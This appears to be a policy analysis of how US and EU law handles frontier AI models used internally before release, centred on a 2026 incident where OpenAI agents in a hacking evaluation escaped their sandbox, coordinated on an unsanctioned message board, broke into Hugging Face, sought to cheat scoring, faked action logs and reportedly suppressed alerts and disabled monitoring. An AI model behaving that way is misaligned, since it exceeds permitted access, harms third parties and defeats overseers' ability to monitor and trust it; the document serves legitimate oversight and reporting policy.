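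The reduction is modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, scored only 33.3% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking even without the data. But removing the data put K3.1 Pro below another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. On Moonshot's figures, publishing the unfiltered version would have given everyone a stronger hacking model than V4.1-Flash.

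Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is less reassuring than the comparison with V4.1-Flash, because the developer of a closed model can still block dangerous requests.

Data removal should also be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills. That takes suitable data and enough hardware to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A well-funded attacker might manage it but would have less need to, since the released model already solves most of the tasks.

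Removing a model's safeguards has little effect on its legal status. California's definition counts only computing operations, and the European Commission does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk tier because it has safeguards, though they can help a provider meet its duty to reduce risks. A cyber test like the one the NSA uses could detect the difference, but the White House framework excludes open models from it.

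## Use inside the company before release

Under SB 53, a developer can keep its strongest model inside the company without publishing a transparency report, as long as no third party has access to the model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the period before release needs its own rules because the companies that build the most advanced systems will also be the first to use them, so both the benefits and the risks will appear first inside those companies. The report describes two main dangers: a model with goals its developer never intended could help build its successors, and a small group could use an unreleased model to gain power without anyone outside noticing.

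METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that safety testing before public release, which is normal in other industries, suits products that mainly endanger their users. Crash tests, for example, protect drivers, who face no risk from a car that hasn't left the factory. But a frontier model on a company's own network can still attack other computers, and a thief can still copy it.

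A company's internal model is also likely to be more dangerous than its public one. Arnold and Llerena (2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They think the gap between private and public models may widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A developer's agents may also work on the systems meant to supervise them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

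### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that week, and a more capable research prototype, which did most of the damage. OpenAI used the prototype only internally and did not intend to release it.

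Warning signs began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and some reached the internet. In late June, agents in another round of hacking tests took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The service failed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on July 7.

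Agents found another way out the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

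Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the breach on July 16 and told law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced this publicly on July 21.

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI or from people it gave access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read unredacted transcripts, so their account of the agents' behavior is fairly strong. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's report.

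The agents broke in during an evaluation, which is not internal use in the ordinary sense. Even New York's original RAISE Act, which counted a developer's own use as deployment, made an exception for evaluation. A broader definition of "deploy" would therefore probably not have covered the break-in. The rules on reporting incidents are more relevant.

### Did California require a report?

In July, California was the only state with a reporting duty in force. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Axios also reported that state laws do not cover what happened. AGORA's text of SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident". The table compares them with the categories in the House of Representatives text of the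 FRONTIER Act.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Did the break-in qualify under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or taking them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always | No; nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Always | Always | No; the harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always | No; nobody was hurt |
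| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to elicit this, and if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same conditions | Disputed |

The fourth category of incident in California's law requires no injury. Its exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was therefore not quite right to report that the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

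The fourth category has three parts, and Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the break-in met all three. On deception, they noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues answered much of this on August 26, after Snow had testified. They found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. Tampering with records that a developer uses to check its models looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

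The second part, about the purpose of the test, is also arguably met. The third, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena consider the incident "quite attenuated" from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. There is a reasonable case on the other side, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI (2026) itself wrote that the incident implied that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Still, proving that a model can break into one company falls short of proving that it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, but it is not the only one the text allows.

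If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due by August 4. It would only have had to give the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description and a statement of whether internal use was involved. OpenAI had already published more than that. A duty to report would matter more for a developer that preferred not to disclose an incident, especially if the victim never traced the attack.

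A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every hack connected with an AI company. That is a reasonable argument for excluding ordinary hacks of AI companies, but a weaker one for excluding a case where the company's own models did the hacking.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older law, so it does not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation of the competition law by each defendant. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Such a suit can punish bad practices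 after harm becomes public, but it does not give the state regular information beforehand.

### Definitions that would have covered it

The FRONTIER Act would have made the break-in reportable as a loss of control, assuming the models were above its compute threshold. The 72-hour deadline would probably have fallen on July 23.

OpenAI might also have had to file an earlier report. On July 5, its staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the internal package service. They had already linked earlier activity on the service to a hacking test. If that gave the company good reason to believe it had lost control of a model, the deadline would have been July 8, the day the later breach began. A report might not have prevented the breach, but officials could have asked why the tests had resumed.

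However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer would not know whether to report an agent that exceeded its instructions by deleting the wrong file. Regulators could also receive many reports. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. A regulator would need a quick way to distinguish serious incidents, such as an agent attacking a hospital, from minor ones, such as an agent ignoring an instruction.

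New York's bill originally required evidence of danger but not injury. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that it covered events such as a model escaping or acting without a user's request, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Nobody would have had to prove deception, but people could still have disputed whether one break-in demonstrates a greater risk of disaster.

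OpenAI has proposed a narrower trigger. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The wording fits the Hugging Face breach closely and is much clearer than "loss of control". But the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own service in June involved no third party's security, so the proposal might not have covered the best early warning. It also wouldn't cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without affecting another company.

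Arnold and Llerena want incident reports to cover whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a security failure. They want an agency to refine this list by regulation. That would adapt better than a fixed statute, though developers would depend on the agency for a clear rule.

Axios's sources said the final copy of the federal framework under Executive Order 14409, presented to companies in August, contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release.

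### What SB 53 requires for internal use

SB 53 regulates internal use mostly through duties that apply only to large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how they secure unreleased weights and how they review risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

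The second duty is to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports.

The phrase "any assessment" weakens the requirement because a company that makes no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarize. The company's framework must describe how it assesses the risk of internal use, which limits this loophole, but the statute sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly it must do so. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to assess less, since they would then have less to report. They suggest minimum requirements to prevent this.

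The FRONTIER Act would tighten these rules. The default interval between summaries would also be three months, but the federal under secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. A large developer's framework would have to cover any decision to use a model internally, whether or not that use is extensive. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside verifier would also have to examine the risks of internal use, so the government would no longer depend only on the company's own summary.

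California also restricts access to the summaries of internal use. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and they are exempt from public records requests. The state's yearly public report, which starts in January 2027, will cover incidents in anonymized form but not these summaries. The law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries. It is therefore unclear whether the emergency office could send a summary showing that an unreleased model had become dangerously good at hacking to the federal officials best placed to act.

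### Internal use in the EU

The EU AI Act excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market, so training and testing a model in Paris does not by itself give a laboratory a provider's duties.

The European Commission considers that some internal use places a model on the market, a view that builds on recital 97 of the EU AI Act. The recital exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

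The word "essential" is hard to apply to AI research. Suppose a developer's private model writes and maintains most of the code behind its public chatbot. On a broad reading, that work is essential to the chatbot, so the private model counts as being on the market. On a narrow reading, the private model is just a tool, because only the model that answers customers is part of the service. The argument for the broad reading is weaker if the private model is used to design experiments for a future product. A recital helps interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself, so the provider could contest the broad reading in court.

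The EU has more influence over a model that the provider does plan to sell there. Under the voluntary code, the provider's duties can begin early in training, starting with a safety framework. The provider then runs lighter tests at points set in advance, such as when the model reaches a certain stage of development or when access widens, and protects the weights against theft. It must finish the full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. These steps can cover months of internal use, but only if the provider intends to release the model.

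The Hugging Face break-in involved both a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale by July 9. The prototype on its own would probably fall outside the act, but if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI had a provider's duties for it. The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach as the code defines it, so OpenAI would have to report it confidentially to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or by about July 25. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no such duty. That could change if the prototype came from the same large pre-training run as a model already on sale, because the Commission would treat the two as one model.

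### Objections and possible triggers

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about a private model. Competitors could learn from a report which research methods work, and hackers could learn which company has weights worth stealing. SB 53 sensibly keeps its summaries confidential, but its limits on sharing go too far if they stop a state office from passing on an urgent warning. The law could let that office share the summaries with a few cleared federal officials without making them public.

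Another objection is that reporting would slow research. Engineers may try dozens of versions of a model in a month, and a public report on each would be mostly wasted work. Periodic reporting avoids this by covering all the work in a period in one report, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for rules based on the company. Arnold and Llerena add that a fixed schedule removes the rush to finish an assessment before a launch. For most incidents, they would accept a short notice first and the details after the company has dealt with the problem.

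Reporting can also discourage openness, because when access is voluntary, the company that says the most about its failures attracts the most criticism. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that while drafting, they worried about making other companies less willing to invite investigators. This worry affected some of their decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Voluntary investigations will always have this weakness, which is an argument for making some access compulsory.

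The hardest objection is that testing has no clear end. A researcher may ask a new model to fix a bug partly to see whether it can and partly because the bug needs fixing. A rule based on the researcher's purpose would be nearly impossible to check, but lawmakers could instead base the rule on facts in the developer's own records.

One such fact is the scale of use, measured by the number of staff, the number of agents or the compute they use. Google DeepMind already extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of some models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so a trigger based on scale could have applied even though the company called the work an evaluation. Such a trigger would not apply to a few agents with access to something important.

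A trigger based on access would require a developer to complete a risk assessment before connecting a model to the open internet, the code used to train its successor, the store of model weights or the systems that monitor other models. Access is a better measure of the danger than the number of users. But the Hugging Face agents had permission to do little more than install software, and they obtained the rest of their access themselves. An access rule would therefore have to cover what a capable model could reach if it broke its restrictions, as well as what the developer had allowed.

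A law could also set rules based on what a model is used for, where that is easy to identify. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, would make developers wait before using new models in AI research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A delay is a far heavier burden than a report, and this one would affect the work that developers consider most valuable.

A rule based on tested capability does not need to distinguish testing from use. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model until stronger security was in place, after concluding that the model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. The safeguards applied because of what the model could do, regardless of whether anyone was using it yet. The weakness of any capability threshold is that someone has to test the model first, and in July the testing itself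 went wrong. Rules for internal use would therefore have to set security standards for the tests as well.
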